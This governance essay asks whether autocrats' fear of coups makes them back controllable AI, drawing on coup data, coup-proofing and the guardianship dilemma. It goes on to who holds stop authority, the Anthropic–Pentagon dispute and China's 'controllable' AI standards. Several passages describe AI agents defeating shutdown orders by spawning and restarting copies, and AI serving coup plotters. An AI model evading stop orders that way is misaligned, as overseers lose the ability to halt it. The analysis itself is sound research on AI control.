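# Whether autocrats' survival interest makes them natural supporters of controllable AI

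## How autocrats lose power, and what it means for AI to be controllable

Whether autocrats are natural supporters of controllable AI is a question in AI governance, the study of how states, companies and international bodies can steer AI development. An autocrat is the leader of a state whom citizens cannot remove through free and fair elections. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, the political scientist Kaire (2026) counts 92 autocracies, including China, which is among the main developers of AI. A worldwide limit on dangerous AI systems would need the consent of at least some of these governments.

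People close to autocrats have historically overthrown them more often than crowds or foreign armies have, so an autocrat has reason to distrust any armed or organized body he does not command. Some writers infer that he will insist on AI that humans can correct and shut down, and will back international limits on systems that act on their own. Others answer that he may prefer a highly autonomous AI that he believes is loyal, because it would free him from relying on soldiers and officials who can betray him. Judging between these views requires knowing how autocrats fall and being clear about what "control" means.

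### Who removes autocrats

The political scientist Milan Svolik assembled data on leaders and ruling coalitions in dictatorships from 1946 to 2008. He counted 303 autocrats who lost power by non-constitutional means in that period, excluding natural deaths and departures under the regime's own rules. Coups removed about 68 percent of them. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) cites an earlier paper by Svolik covering 1945 to 2002 and reports a similar share, more than two thirds.

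By definition, insiders carry out coups. Powell and Thyne, who maintain a running list of coups, define one as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive, and they count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Edward Luttwak's 1969 handbook on coups, the starting point for Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999), describes a small group that seizes a small but critical part of the state and uses it to cut the government off from the rest. Success depends partly on speed and on everyone else's willingness to accept the new rulers. A guard commander is dangerous because he already has weapons and access to the building, while an outsider has to gather a crowd in the open. In Niger in July 2023, according to allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Joins a List of Recent Coups in West Africa*, the presidential guard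 overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum. Bazoum had won an election, so he does not count as an autocrat, but guards can overthrow an autocrat in the same way.

The 68 percent figure should be read with care because it covers only irregular exits, over six decades. *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2014) extended Svolik's data to 2012 and counted exits of every kind. Coups accounted for about half of all exits in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than one in ten in the decade before the paper was written. Revolts rose from 4 percent of exits to 12 percent after the Cold War, and to a quarter between 2010 and 2012. Coups have since come back in one region, Africa, where *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) counts eleven between 2020 and 2025, some of them against elected presidents. Foreign powers also still remove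 autocrats. A US raid ended Nicolás Maduro's rule in Venezuela in January 2026.

The record therefore gives rulers today reason to fear more than their own officers. Still, the decline in coups is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Rulers have worked hard to prevent coups, and *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, an article on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that these efforts prolong their time in office while the underlying risk stays high. Revolts also depend on insiders. Paine (2022) points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can betray a ruler without staging a coup, by declining to defend him against a crowd.

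### Coup-proofing

Coup-proofing refers to measures a ruler takes to make it harder for his own forces to overthrow him, though they also make those forces somewhat less competent. The best-known measure is parallel forces, which are armed bodies outside the regular army that answer to the ruler through a separate chain of command. Ülgül and Demir, who study Turkey, mention border guards, secret police and bodyguard units. Quinlivan explains that a parallel force has to be near the capital, carry the same kind of weapons as the army, and be willing to fight whichever units advance on the palace, but does not have to be able to win a civil war.

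Autocrats also protect themselves through their choice of personnel. They rotate commanders between posts before any can build a personal following. They purge officers whose loyalty they doubt by dismissing, jailing or killing them. They appoint relatives and in-laws to the posts from which a coup would have to start. Many also run several security agencies with overlapping duties, so that each watches the army and the other agencies and reports to the ruler separately.

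Saddam Hussein used most of these in Iraq. He became president in mid-1979 and within weeks began a purge of the ruling Baath Party and the Revolutionary Command Council, the country's highest governing body. Party files recorded every member's tribal ties, and Quinlivan describes how Saddam used this information to place trusted men in key positions and sideline those he doubted. He married two of his daughters to important officials. His parallel force was the Republican Guard, which he filled with Baathists and increasingly with men from Tikrit, his home town. When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, the guard was a single oversized brigade, and it stayed out of the invasion because its job was to stop coups. It joined the fighting only after the army had stalled at the city of Khorramshahr, and even then one unit went back to the capital to protect the regime.

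As that brigade shows, a ruler who keeps his most trusted troops at home fights his wars with the rest of his forces. The Popular Army, a Baathist militia that may have reached 650,000 men during the war with Iran, was supposed to be loyal but was badly trained, and it often collapsed under attack. Saudi Arabia, another of Quinlivan's cases, restricted the fuel its air force could carry on training flights, which limited how far its pilots could fly.

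A ruler's own kin are also too few to fill an army. Saddam's tribe made up about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population, or some 20,000 people in the 1990s. Quinlivan calculates that a community needs more than 70,000 members to supply 10,000 soldiers aged 20 to 39, roughly the lower ranks of one division, even if every man of that age serves. The tribe could not have filled a third of a division. Every ruler of a large country therefore has to arm people he does not fully trust, and people worry about AI-enabled coups because machines could do the work of those soldiers.

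### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him, but keeping it weak leaves him exposed to his other enemies. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma.

McMahon and Slantchev built a small model to see whether the dilemma is as tight as it sounds. A ruler appoints a general of competence $\theta$ and gives him military resources $m$. The general can stay loyal and keep a benefit $b$, his share of the good things that the existing order provides, or he can pay a cost $c$ and attempt a coup for the whole prize, which has the value 1. His coup succeeds with probability $\theta m/(\theta m+1)$. Afterwards an outside enemy of strength $T$ attacks, and a general who is still in place defeats it with probability $\theta m/(\theta m+T)$. Putting these together, a coup is worth attempting only if

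$$\frac{\theta m}{\theta m+T}\left(\frac{\theta m}{\theta m+1}-b\right)>c$$

As $T$ grows, the left side shrinks, because a general gains little by seizing a state that an enemy is about to conquer. Suppose that competence is 1, resources are 4, the loyal general's benefit is 0.3 and the loss from a coup is 0.1. The left side is 0.4 when the enemy's strength is 1, so the general should stage a coup, but it falls to 0.05 when the enemy's strength is 36, so he should stay loyal.

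On this account, a serious threat that everyone understands makes the army less dangerous to the ruler. The army becomes more dangerous when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who expects a strong enemy may give the general resources of 4, and if the general knows the enemy is actually weak, those resources are enough to tempt him to be disloyal. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about threats causes disloyalty, whereas older work blamed the threats themselves.

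Paine is less confident that an outside enemy will keep the army loyal. In his model, a competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little motive to save the ruler from an uprising. Such an army reliably stands by him only against a radical movement that threatens the whole elite. In both models, the guards' loyalty depends on what they expect to gain, and a ruler can misjudge that.

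### Loyalty against competence

The guardianship dilemma is about the strength of a force. A related problem, the loyalty-competence trade-off, is about the ability of the person in charge of it. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled this trade-off in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), where the vizier is the ruler's chief agent. A competent vizier is better at judging how strong the ruler's enemies are, and therefore when betrayal is worthwhile. A less competent one is more loyal on average and will work for less. But a fool cannot tell real dangers from false ones and wastes resources on both, so the ruler chooses someone in between, who is a worse adviser than he could have had. Gehlbach, who calls Egorov and Sonin's model the first of this trade-off, is working with two colleagues on a version in which the agent can try to take the ruler's place through a palace or military coup.

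McMahon and Slantchev reject the idea that rulers should want incompetent officers. They argue that competence costs the ruler nothing, while tanks and salaries cost money, so he does better to hire able generals and give them fewer resources. As evidence, they offer the careers of Saddam's senior officers after the war with Iran. Much of the disagreement depends on what competence means. In their formula, competence ($\theta$) and resources ($m$) appear only multiplied together, so a ruler can always offset a general's ability by cutting his budget. The vizier in Egorov and Sonin's model is instead good at judging when to betray the ruler, and a smaller budget does not take that skill away. Both kinds of competence exist in real officers, so the trade-off between loyalty and competence is probably real, but weaker where a ruler can easily limit his agents' resources.

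### Personalist and institutionalized regimes

How much of this falls on the ruler alone depends on the kind of autocracy. In a personalist regime, one person controls appointments, policy and the security forces with little check from party or army. In an institutionalized regime, a party, an army or a royal family can constrain the ruler and outlast him. When he falls, his colleagues often replace him and the regime carries on. Below, "regime security" means the survival of the ruler and the ruling group, not the security of the country. In an institutionalized regime, the group may decide that its survival requires a new ruler.

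Kaire makes a similar distinction between strong and weak elites. Where party officials and officers are strong, a dictator has to keep them content or risk a coup; where they are weak, he can ignore them. Cuba became more institutionalized in the late 2010s, when Raúl Castro extended the party's role and the military gained more autonomy. China is harder to place. Svolik's book treats it as a country where leaders change regularly through institutions, but Kaire, writing fourteen years later, describes Xi Jinping drawing control of the AI sector toward his inner circle, with one of his closest allies heading a new Central Science and Technology Commission. A prediction about autocrats that holds where elites are strong may fail where they are weak, and a regime can shift between the two over time.

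### What controllable means

A rival power center is any body or system that can act against the ruler without his permission. Generals and guard commanders are examples, and an AI system could become one too. Whether it does depends on several properties that writers often treat as one and call "control".

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people rarely explain what control is, even in long discussions of losing control of AI. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and subordinates whose goals are close enough to one's own. The definition is deliberately broad, so it includes cases where people lose control because AI has disrupted something they depend on, even if no AI has taken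 control of anything. They also insist that control is relative to a person or group and to a level of goals, so one party may have it while another has lost it.

For the question about autocrats, narrower terms are more useful.

AI is *controllable* when identified humans can, in practice, direct it, correct it and shut it down. A decree that gives a minister authority over a system does not make it controllable if the minister cannot find all the machines it runs on.

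An AI is *corrigible* when it does not resist correction or shutdown by those responsible for it. Corrigibility is a disposition of the system, whereas controllability also depends on the people, machines and procedures around it. A corrigible AI is out of control if no one can give it orders, while an AI that would resist can still be controllable if it is weak and runs on one computer in a locked room.

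AI is *autonomous* to the extent that it acts on its own judgment over long periods, without a human approving each step. An autonomous AI can still be corrigible. For example, it might run a port for a month unsupervised but stop at once when its operator tells it to.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against the will of everyone responsible for them and cannot be stopped in time. The word "everyone" excludes cases where a general or a company firmly controls the AI and the ruler does not, although this would frighten a ruler just as much. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) make the same distinction in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, noting that a faction can keep full control of a population of AI agents after the lawful authority has lost it. Who should control the AI is a separate and difficult question.

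### Obedient but hard to stop

An AI can behave well and still be hard to stop, or behave badly and be easy to stop. For example, an interior ministry might have an AI manage its network of border cameras, with an instruction to keep the network running through any failure. The AI follows the instruction by setting up copies of itself at three backup sites. When the minister later orders a shutdown and an engineer turns off the main site, the backup software registers an outage and starts a copy. The cameras stay on, although neither the AI nor the backup software has disobeyed an instruction. By contrast, a program on one office computer might draft police reports and invent half the evidence in them, but a clerk could stop it by unplugging the computer.

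Sahoo and Shenk worked through a more careful version of the camera case, in which five AI agents help run a government's computing. The executive has ordered a dangerous workload to stop. A scheduling agent classifies the workload as critical and creates a standby copy, which the order doesn't cover because it applies only to copies registered when officials issued it. A second agent, whose task is continuity of service, restarts the copy. Both agents act within their permissions. None of the five can defeat the order alone from the starting state, but 10 of the 31 possible groupings can. If officials notice and stop the workload again, the same pair can make another copy. The analysis was a pen-and-paper exercise on one invented architecture, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it would be.

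A stop order held in every modeled case only if it covered later copies, required proof of where each instance came from, and left systems off when in doubt. Such an order also blocks some legitimate restarts. That drawback would matter to a ruler who wants his air defenses to restart automatically after an attack, and he might reasonably decide not to accept it.

In the same model, the risky emergency permissions came in pairs, and a different office had approved each permission in a pair. Coup-proofed states split authority among agencies that watch and distrust one another. This makes it hard for officers to conspire, but it may also leave no official below the ruler able to notice what two separately approved systems can do together.

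## The argument that rulers who fear rivals will want controllable AI

Max Tegmark, an AI scientist, made this argument in an interview that CNBC published in December 2024 and Newsio's *China’s AI balancing act* reposted. He heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has called for a pause in advanced AI development. In his view, the United States does not need to talk China out of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that can outsmart humans. He said Beijing would have a reason to hold back even if the United States did not exist, because its leaders "want to be in control". As support, he repeated a story about Elon Musk warning Chinese officials that a superintelligence would end up running their country.

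Tegmark's claim depends partly on his belief that people are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. According to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*, he told the technology conference in 2024 that whoever gets AGI first will lose control to a "future machine species". A ruler who agrees has a reason to refuse AGI altogether, but one who trusts his engineers to control it has a reason only to supervise them closely.

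In 2017, China announced that it would overtake the United States in AI by 2030. The news editor Craig Addison responded in the South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*. He thought that winning the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, would be a Pyrrhic victory for the Communist Party, whose censors ban even supernatural stories because, as he saw it, such stories suggest powers that the Party cannot control. He still thought Beijing had to compete because the Americans and others already were, and that a totalitarian government would be more likely than a company such as Google to keep its superintelligence locked up.

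Campaigners for a treaty draw a more hopeful conclusion. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants governments to halt the largest AI projects, argues in its *FAQ* that China's "more controlling government" has even more reason to fear uncontrollable AI, and so should want a treaty if it binds other countries and has real enforcement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also advocates an international halt, collected statements by Chinese officials and scientists in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In one of them, from 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations called for ensuring that mankind can "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI chose these public statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, and they are not evidence of how officials weigh AI against their other aims.

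### The argument in seven steps

The full argument has four premises about rulers and AI and three conclusions, each a premise for the next. For each premise and conclusion, the right-hand column gives an observation that would count against it.

| | Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rulers put staying in power above most other aims. | Rulers often gamble their hold on power for wealth, glory or doctrine when they have a safer choice. |
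| 2 | They suppress rival power centers. | Rulers leave strong bodies outside their command alone for years, even when they do not need them. |
| 3 | AI beyond human control would be a rival power center. | Capable AI systems that nobody can shut down run for years without affecting who gives orders or who obeys them. |
| 4 | Rulers will recognize this in time. | Rulers hand weapons or key offices to AI that their own engineers say they cannot stop. |
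| 5 | So they will demand controllable AI at home. | A ruler who says he fears loss of control lets developers deploy powerful systems with no tested way to shut them down. |
| 6 | So they will back international limits. | A government with strict rules at home opposes limits that would bind its rivals equally. |
| 7 | So they will accept the checks that make limits work. | A government signs a limit and then refuses every check that could expose a violation. |

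Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, at least for capable systems, because an AI that nobody can stop is able to act against the ruler.

The later conclusions are less certain than the earlier ones because they depend on more steps. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an 80 percent chance of holding if all the steps before it hold. The argument then has about a 33 percent chance of holding through the conclusion about controllable AI at home, and about a 21 percent chance of holding through the one about inspections. A government could also reach any of these outcomes for other reasons. For example, it might admit inspectors in exchange for advanced chips. The figures therefore apply only to this argument and are not estimates of how likely inspections are.

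### Four separate acts

A ruler can refuse to build AGI, build it under tight control, sign a declaration or admit inspectors, and can do any one of these without doing the others.

A ruler who refuses to build AGI gives up whatever wealth and military strength it would bring, and a rival may get them instead. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, told CNBC that she would not count on China to limit its AI capabilities out of fear for Party rule. She said people had made similar predictions about the internet, and all of them proved false. She expected China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what it may do inside the country. Her comparison is good evidence that the Party trusts itself to control a technology it fears, but weaker evidence about AI that nobody could control, since the internet has no goals of its own and cannot resist a censor.

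Building AI under tight control is the natural choice for officials who think they can control it. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

A ruler gives up very little by making a declaration. When Jon Bateman interviewed Nate Soares, MIRI's president, for *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), Soares welcomed Chinese officials' signals of openness but granted that many people would justifiably worry that such signals are easy to give. MIRI's list of statements does not show China accepting a cap on AI development or a foreign inspection. A ruler would also not command the inspectors, so the distrust of outsiders that supports premise 2 counts against premise 7.

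Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, describes Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, during which Xi said that AI "must be kept under human control". The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. Earlier that month, when American AI leaders called for slower development, China's foreign ministry had dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, though the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that the article did not call for slowing down. At least some people in the Party seem to have recognized the danger, as premise 4 predicts, without supporting the kind of limit that premise 6 predicts.

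Tegmark would probably reply that it is too early to judge. He expects the United States and China each to impose safety standards on their own companies first, for their own protection. After that, he thinks, they would start to worry about AGI in a country such as North Korea and push the rest of the world into a moratorium. It is reasonable to expect some interest in international limits, because strict rules at home do not protect a ruler from an uncontrolled system built abroad.

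### Whether survival comes first

Autocrats care a great deal about staying in power, but this motive is hard to distinguish from their other motives. Wealth pays for soldiers and victory impresses officers, so almost anything a ruler does can look like a survival strategy afterward. The informative cases are those in which pursuing another aim puts his survival at risk.

Opening an economy is one such case. A political scientist writing in Fortune (2026) explains that regime insiders often see economic liberalization as a threat because it strengthens business owners and opposition leaders who may later force their way into power. Where the insiders are strong, a ruler who liberalizes risks a coup. Many rulers have still accepted some danger for the sake of growth, and some then used force to contain it. In about half of all autocracies, liberalization led to more violent rule. Saddam Hussein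 likewise took an enormous risk by invading Iran, but kept his best guards at home. In both cases, rulers still pursued other aims, but the need to survive limited how they did so.

Succession further complicates the argument. If a ruler names an heir, his followers have someone else to serve, but if he doesn't, they are left to fight over his place. Both problems get worse as he ages, and AI might appear to help with both. Addison suggests that a superintelligence might improve medical care to extend the lives of a country's leaders. A 75-year-old ruler might accept some risk of losing control in ten years if the same technology could keep him alive until then.

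China's treatment of its AI companies also suggests that control competes with other aims. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, says that the Communist Party tends to use technology for economic growth when it feels technologically weak and to tighten ideological control when it feels strong. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, China prioritized economic stimulus and flexible regulation so that its companies could catch up with American ones. If the Party had seen advanced AI mainly as a threat to its rule, its companies' lag would have been a poor reason to loosen regulation. The Party may still have been concerned with survival, since economic weakness also endangers a regime.

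Premise 1 is therefore most reliable when the danger is close and easy to see, such as a guard commander with many allies. Losing control of AI is a more distant and disputed danger, while AI may bring economic growth and weapons within a few years.

### Whether rulers suppress every rival

Premise 2 is too strong. Almost every autocrat keeps an army because he needs one to fight foreign enemies and rebels, and he relies on coup-proofing to contain it. A more accurate premise is that rulers suppress the rival power centers they can do without and weaken the ones they need.

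China's AI developers seem to be among those that the Party needs. Carnegie describes officials inviting leading AI figures to high-level Party meetings and encouraging local governments to put AI into critical infrastructure faster. If rulers treat AI itself as they treat armies, they will build it but restrict it tightly, and it will perform worse as a result. The Saudi pilots who trained with little fuel were less of a danger to the palace but also less prepared for war. Addison saw the same problem with a confined superintelligence, which would be less useful against a rival's unrestricted one. A cautious winner of the race would therefore, in effect, lose to the runner-up.

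A foreign threat makes it harder for a ruler to keep tight control over his AI systems. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a strong enemy nearby helps to keep a general loyal, so the ruler can safely give him more resources. A ruler who fears falling behind in AI may similarly decide to give his own systems more power. Lawfare reports that both Washington and Beijing fear losing out if they slow down. But a foreign threat may not keep an AI loyal, because an AI pursuing its own goals might not have something to lose if the enemy wins, as the general does.

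### What is special about autocrats

Elected leaders, like autocrats, fear losing control to AI and are tempted by the power that controllable AI would bring. Several people make the argument without mentioning regime type. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, in Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, said that all countries want to prevent an AI takeover and would gladly share a method for doing so. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that "nobody wins in a race to be the first to lose control". He also said that a superintelligence that its owner could steer might be very attractive to states that want the power it would bring.

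Events in September 2026 offer little evidence that autocrats favor limits on AI more than democratic leaders do. Lee reports that while Beijing was dismissing calls for a slowdown, President Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. This is a single episode between two competing powers, so their rivalry may have hidden any effect of regime type.

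There are still reasons to expect autocrats and elected leaders to differ. Losing power is usually more dangerous for an autocrat, who may be imprisoned or killed, than for an elected leader. A middle-aged autocrat may also expect to be in office when a danger fifteen years away arrives, whereas a president with a four-year term can leave it to a successor. An autocrat can also act faster, with no independent court or legislature to stop him, but this is an advantage only if he has understood the danger. Democracy Digest's *How democracy can defend humanity against AI’s catastrophic outcomes* warns that without checks and balances, dictators may make bad decisions with unwarranted confidence.

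An autocrat may be badly placed to understand the danger AI poses to him. In *The Code War* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), US Air Force officer Emanuel Prodan argues that AI threatens autocracies more than democracies because autocracies already struggle to get honest feedback from the public. An AI that gives answers likely to win approval would repeat what the ruling party already believes, and the party's leaders could feel secure until the regime failed. Prodan offers reasoning but no data. If he is right, autocrats have more to fear from AI than elected leaders do, which supports the argument. But they are also less likely to notice the danger in time, which undermines premise 4.

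Autocrats differ most clearly from elected leaders in how much they fear AI in other people's hands. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke writes that Beijing's more immediate fear is that AI could help humans tear society apart, rather than that AI agents will go rogue. Opponents who use AI to organize a campaign are part of ordinary politics for an elected leader, but an autocrat may see them as the start of an uprising. That fear gives him a reason to censor chatbots and decide who may use powerful models, but not to limit how independently his own systems act. He could even respond to it by using a highly autonomous AI to watch his citizens.

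## Controllable by whom: the ruler, the state or the developer

A government that calls for controllable AI rarely specifies who should control it. Its officials could be making any of four demands.

*Personal obedience* means that the AI does what the ruler himself orders, whatever the law or his ministers want.

*Obedience to an office* means that the AI follows whoever lawfully holds a post, within the rules for that post. It would obey a new defense minister as soon as he was appointed and stop obeying the old one.

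*Safe speech* means that the AI says nothing that could harm the regime politically.

*Stoppability* means that some human can always stop the AI.

An AI can meet one of these demands and fail the others. For example, it might consistently praise the ruler but still resist being shut down.

AI safety researchers use "controllable" chiefly to mean that an AI can be stopped. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) paraphrases a definition of corrigibility by Nate Soares and colleagues. The AI must not resist shutdown or try to press its own shutdown button, and any successors it builds must also respect shutdown. The definition does not specify who may press the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with a more general "shutdown request" and applies the requirement only in specified circumstances. A designer could use those circumstances to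 specify whose requests count, but would still have to decide who that should be.

Some proposals do name a controller. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), the AI's only aim is to help one "principal" correct its flaws and mistakes. An AI that refuses its principal's order to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, for example, fails this standard. The design would work equally well for any principal, including a dictator. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) tries to avoid this result by distinguishing a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions. It says that designing agents that defer to legitimate authority but resist misuse is an unsolved problem. During a coup, the two sides are fighting over who counts as legitimate.

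Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that even a perfectly aligned AI would be catastrophic if it loyally served someone staging a coup.

### Three orders at once

Suppose an AI commands the armed drones and security gates around a capital's government district. The ruler orders it to arrest the defense minister, whom he suspects of plotting. The minister orders the drones back to base. The engineer who holds the shutdown key orders the system to shut down because she believes it has started to mistake civilians for attackers.

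An AI built to obey the ruler personally arrests the minister and ignores the engineer, unless the ruler has told it to listen to her. The minister is then no longer much of a threat, but anyone who can impersonate the ruler becomes one. The AI has to recognize him by his voice, a password or a device, and an aide who controls these can give orders in his name. If the ruler has a stroke, the drones obey either nobody or whoever picks up the device. The developer could also have secretly made the AI loyal to someone else.

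If the AI obeys offices rather than individuals, it refuses a ruler who orders an arrest without a judge's warrant when the law requires one. The ruler then has to fear the people who write and interpret the rules, as well as any colleagues entitled to dismiss him. If a party committee votes him out, the drones immediately obey his successor. Forethought favors research on a design of this kind, "law-following AI", for use in government. It points out that several South Korean commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024, and that personally loyal AI might have obeyed. A personalist ruler would consider such refusals a defect, but the ruling group in an institutionalized regime might welcome them because they protect the group from its own leader.

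Training the AI to speak safely does not help it choose among the three orders. It could publish a tribute to the ruler while following the minister's instructions to send the drones back to base, leaving the palace undefended, so anyone with access to its command channel is a potential danger to the ruler.

If the AI is built to be stoppable, the drones land when the engineer turns her key, whether she is right about the civilians or is being paid by the minister. She cannot order the drones to shoot anyone, but if the minister's troops are waiting outside the district, she does not need to, because grounding the drones lets the troops in. She therefore has the same power as a guard commander in an ordinary palace.

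Her key could also save the ruler if the minister had taken over the drones. Whether it helps or threatens him depends on which side relies on the AI. A ruler who replaces more of his soldiers with machines has more to fear from anyone who can turn the machines off.

A ruler might combine two of the designs by making the AI obey him personally and holding the only shutdown key. The AI would count as corrigible as long as it did not resist him. But if it were mistaking civilians for attackers, an engineer who noticed could not stop it, and the ruler, the only person who could, would be busy dealing with a suspected coup.

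### The power to stop

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that stopping an AI is a legal and institutional practice as well as a technical one. Someone has to decide "who may stop what, under what conditions, and against whose objection". Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven.

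The clearest dispute over this power so far took place in a democracy. In early 2026, the US Department of War demanded that the AI company Anthropic allow its model Claude to be put to any lawful use. In effect, the department wanted the model to obey a government office, while the company wanted to keep its own bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused, and the department ordered its products removed from military systems within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that officials were alarmed when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. An under secretary wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working.

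Anthropic replied that it had no such power. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told the court it could neither see what a model was doing nor shut it down once the Pentagon had deployed it. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion two to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the department could not rely on models "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges also cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The dissenting judge thought that the law covered deliberate subversion, and that a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions was not engaged in it.

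The court's reasoning about training matters for autocrats too. A developer without a kill switch still has influence over any customer who needs the next version. A ruler can threaten his own developers, but he has less power over foreign developers and their governments. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not restore them worldwide until July 1. Any government that had built its border control or policing on those models would have suddenly lost access to them because of another government's order.

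A ruler who worries about the people able to stop his AI can split the authority to stop it, keep that authority for himself or abolish it. All three options are familiar from coup-proofing.

The power to shut down the AI can be split in two ways, with opposite risks. If any one of three officials can stop the AI alone, a real emergency will almost certainly end in a shutdown, but the ruler needs all three to be loyal. If all three must agree, one traitor cannot disarm the ruler's guards, but one absent or timid official can keep a dangerous system running. Suppose, for illustration, that each official independently has a 10 percent chance of being disloyal and a 10 percent chance of failing to act in an emergency.

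| Who can stop the AI | Chance that traitors could disarm the guards | Chance that a real emergency goes unstopped |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 27% | 0.1% |
| All three together | 0.1% | 27% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

A safety researcher would look first at the right-hand column, and a ruler who fears his officers would look first at the middle one. Requiring any two of three looks like a good compromise only because the calculation assumes the three act independently. Plotters recruit one another, so joint treason is more likely than the table implies. Choosing the three from rival agencies would reduce that risk, but they might then suspect a trick when a colleague asks for help shutting down the palace's defenses.

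The same conflict arises over who can start an operation. Forethought suggests requiring several people to authorize the use of autonomous weapons, so that no single commander can use them against the public. A cautious designer might add a stop button that any one of those people could press. Many autocrats would instead want to be the only person able to start or stop an operation.

A ruler who keeps sole authority to stop an AI system removes the risk of disloyal officials sharing that power, but he may be asleep, ill or unable to judge the danger when a decision is needed. Perez distinguishes whose knowledge counts from who has the authority to stop a system. Even a ruler with sole authority depends on technicians to maintain the shutdown mechanism and on engineers to tell him when to use it. The engineers can mislead him into stopping a safe system or leaving a dangerous one running.

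If the ruler abolishes the authority to switch off his AI guards, no one can use it to betray him. The guards will obey him personally for as long as they remain loyal, but no one will be able to stop them if they turn on him. While they remained loyal, he could truthfully tell foreign diplomats that his AI was under control, meaning only that it obeyed him.

### What Beijing has meant by "controllable"

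China's leaders have used the word "controllable" for years. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, examined their standard call to ensure that AI is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" and judged from its context that it referred mainly to national security and sovereign control, not the technical safety of AI systems. On that reading, an imported AI that its American developer could always shut down would not count as controllable, but a Chinese system that no engineer could stop might.

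The translation has a slash because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". It can cover protection against rogue AI, stolen passwords or banned opinions. Chinese officials used "security" in the English title of their national standard for chatbots, while the American translators of the same document mostly used "safety".

"Controllable" has since also taken on a meaning closer to "stoppable". In 2021, an expert committee of China's science ministry called for AI to be "always under human control", and Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative adopted similar language in October 2023. In July 2024, the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety. Sheehan noted that they listed this system after food, drug and biological safety, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. He concluded that they had large-scale threats to the public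 in mind, though which ones remained unclear.

"Human control" doesn't specify who is in control, but in China the answer is probably the Party. Nicholas Bequelin, who studies China at Yale Law School, writes in The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* that in Chinese political thinking, AI is an instrument and the Party ultimately owns its effects on society. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, considers ideological control and regime security central to what Beijing means by AI safety. She also describes the state's power over developers. It barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it investigated the firm's sale to Meta, and later blocked the deal. A Chinese company that tried to restrict the army's use of its model, as Anthropic did, would risk much more than losing a contract.

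Beijing has the most developed rules for safe speech by chatbots. Chinese law requires providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets out how to test for this. It lists 31 risks, starting with incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Others include discrimination, theft of trade secrets and violations of privacy.

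Under the standard, a company samples each source of training data and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be free of those risks. The company also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. A model cannot pass by refusing every sensitive question, because the standard requires at least 500 questions that it should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs.

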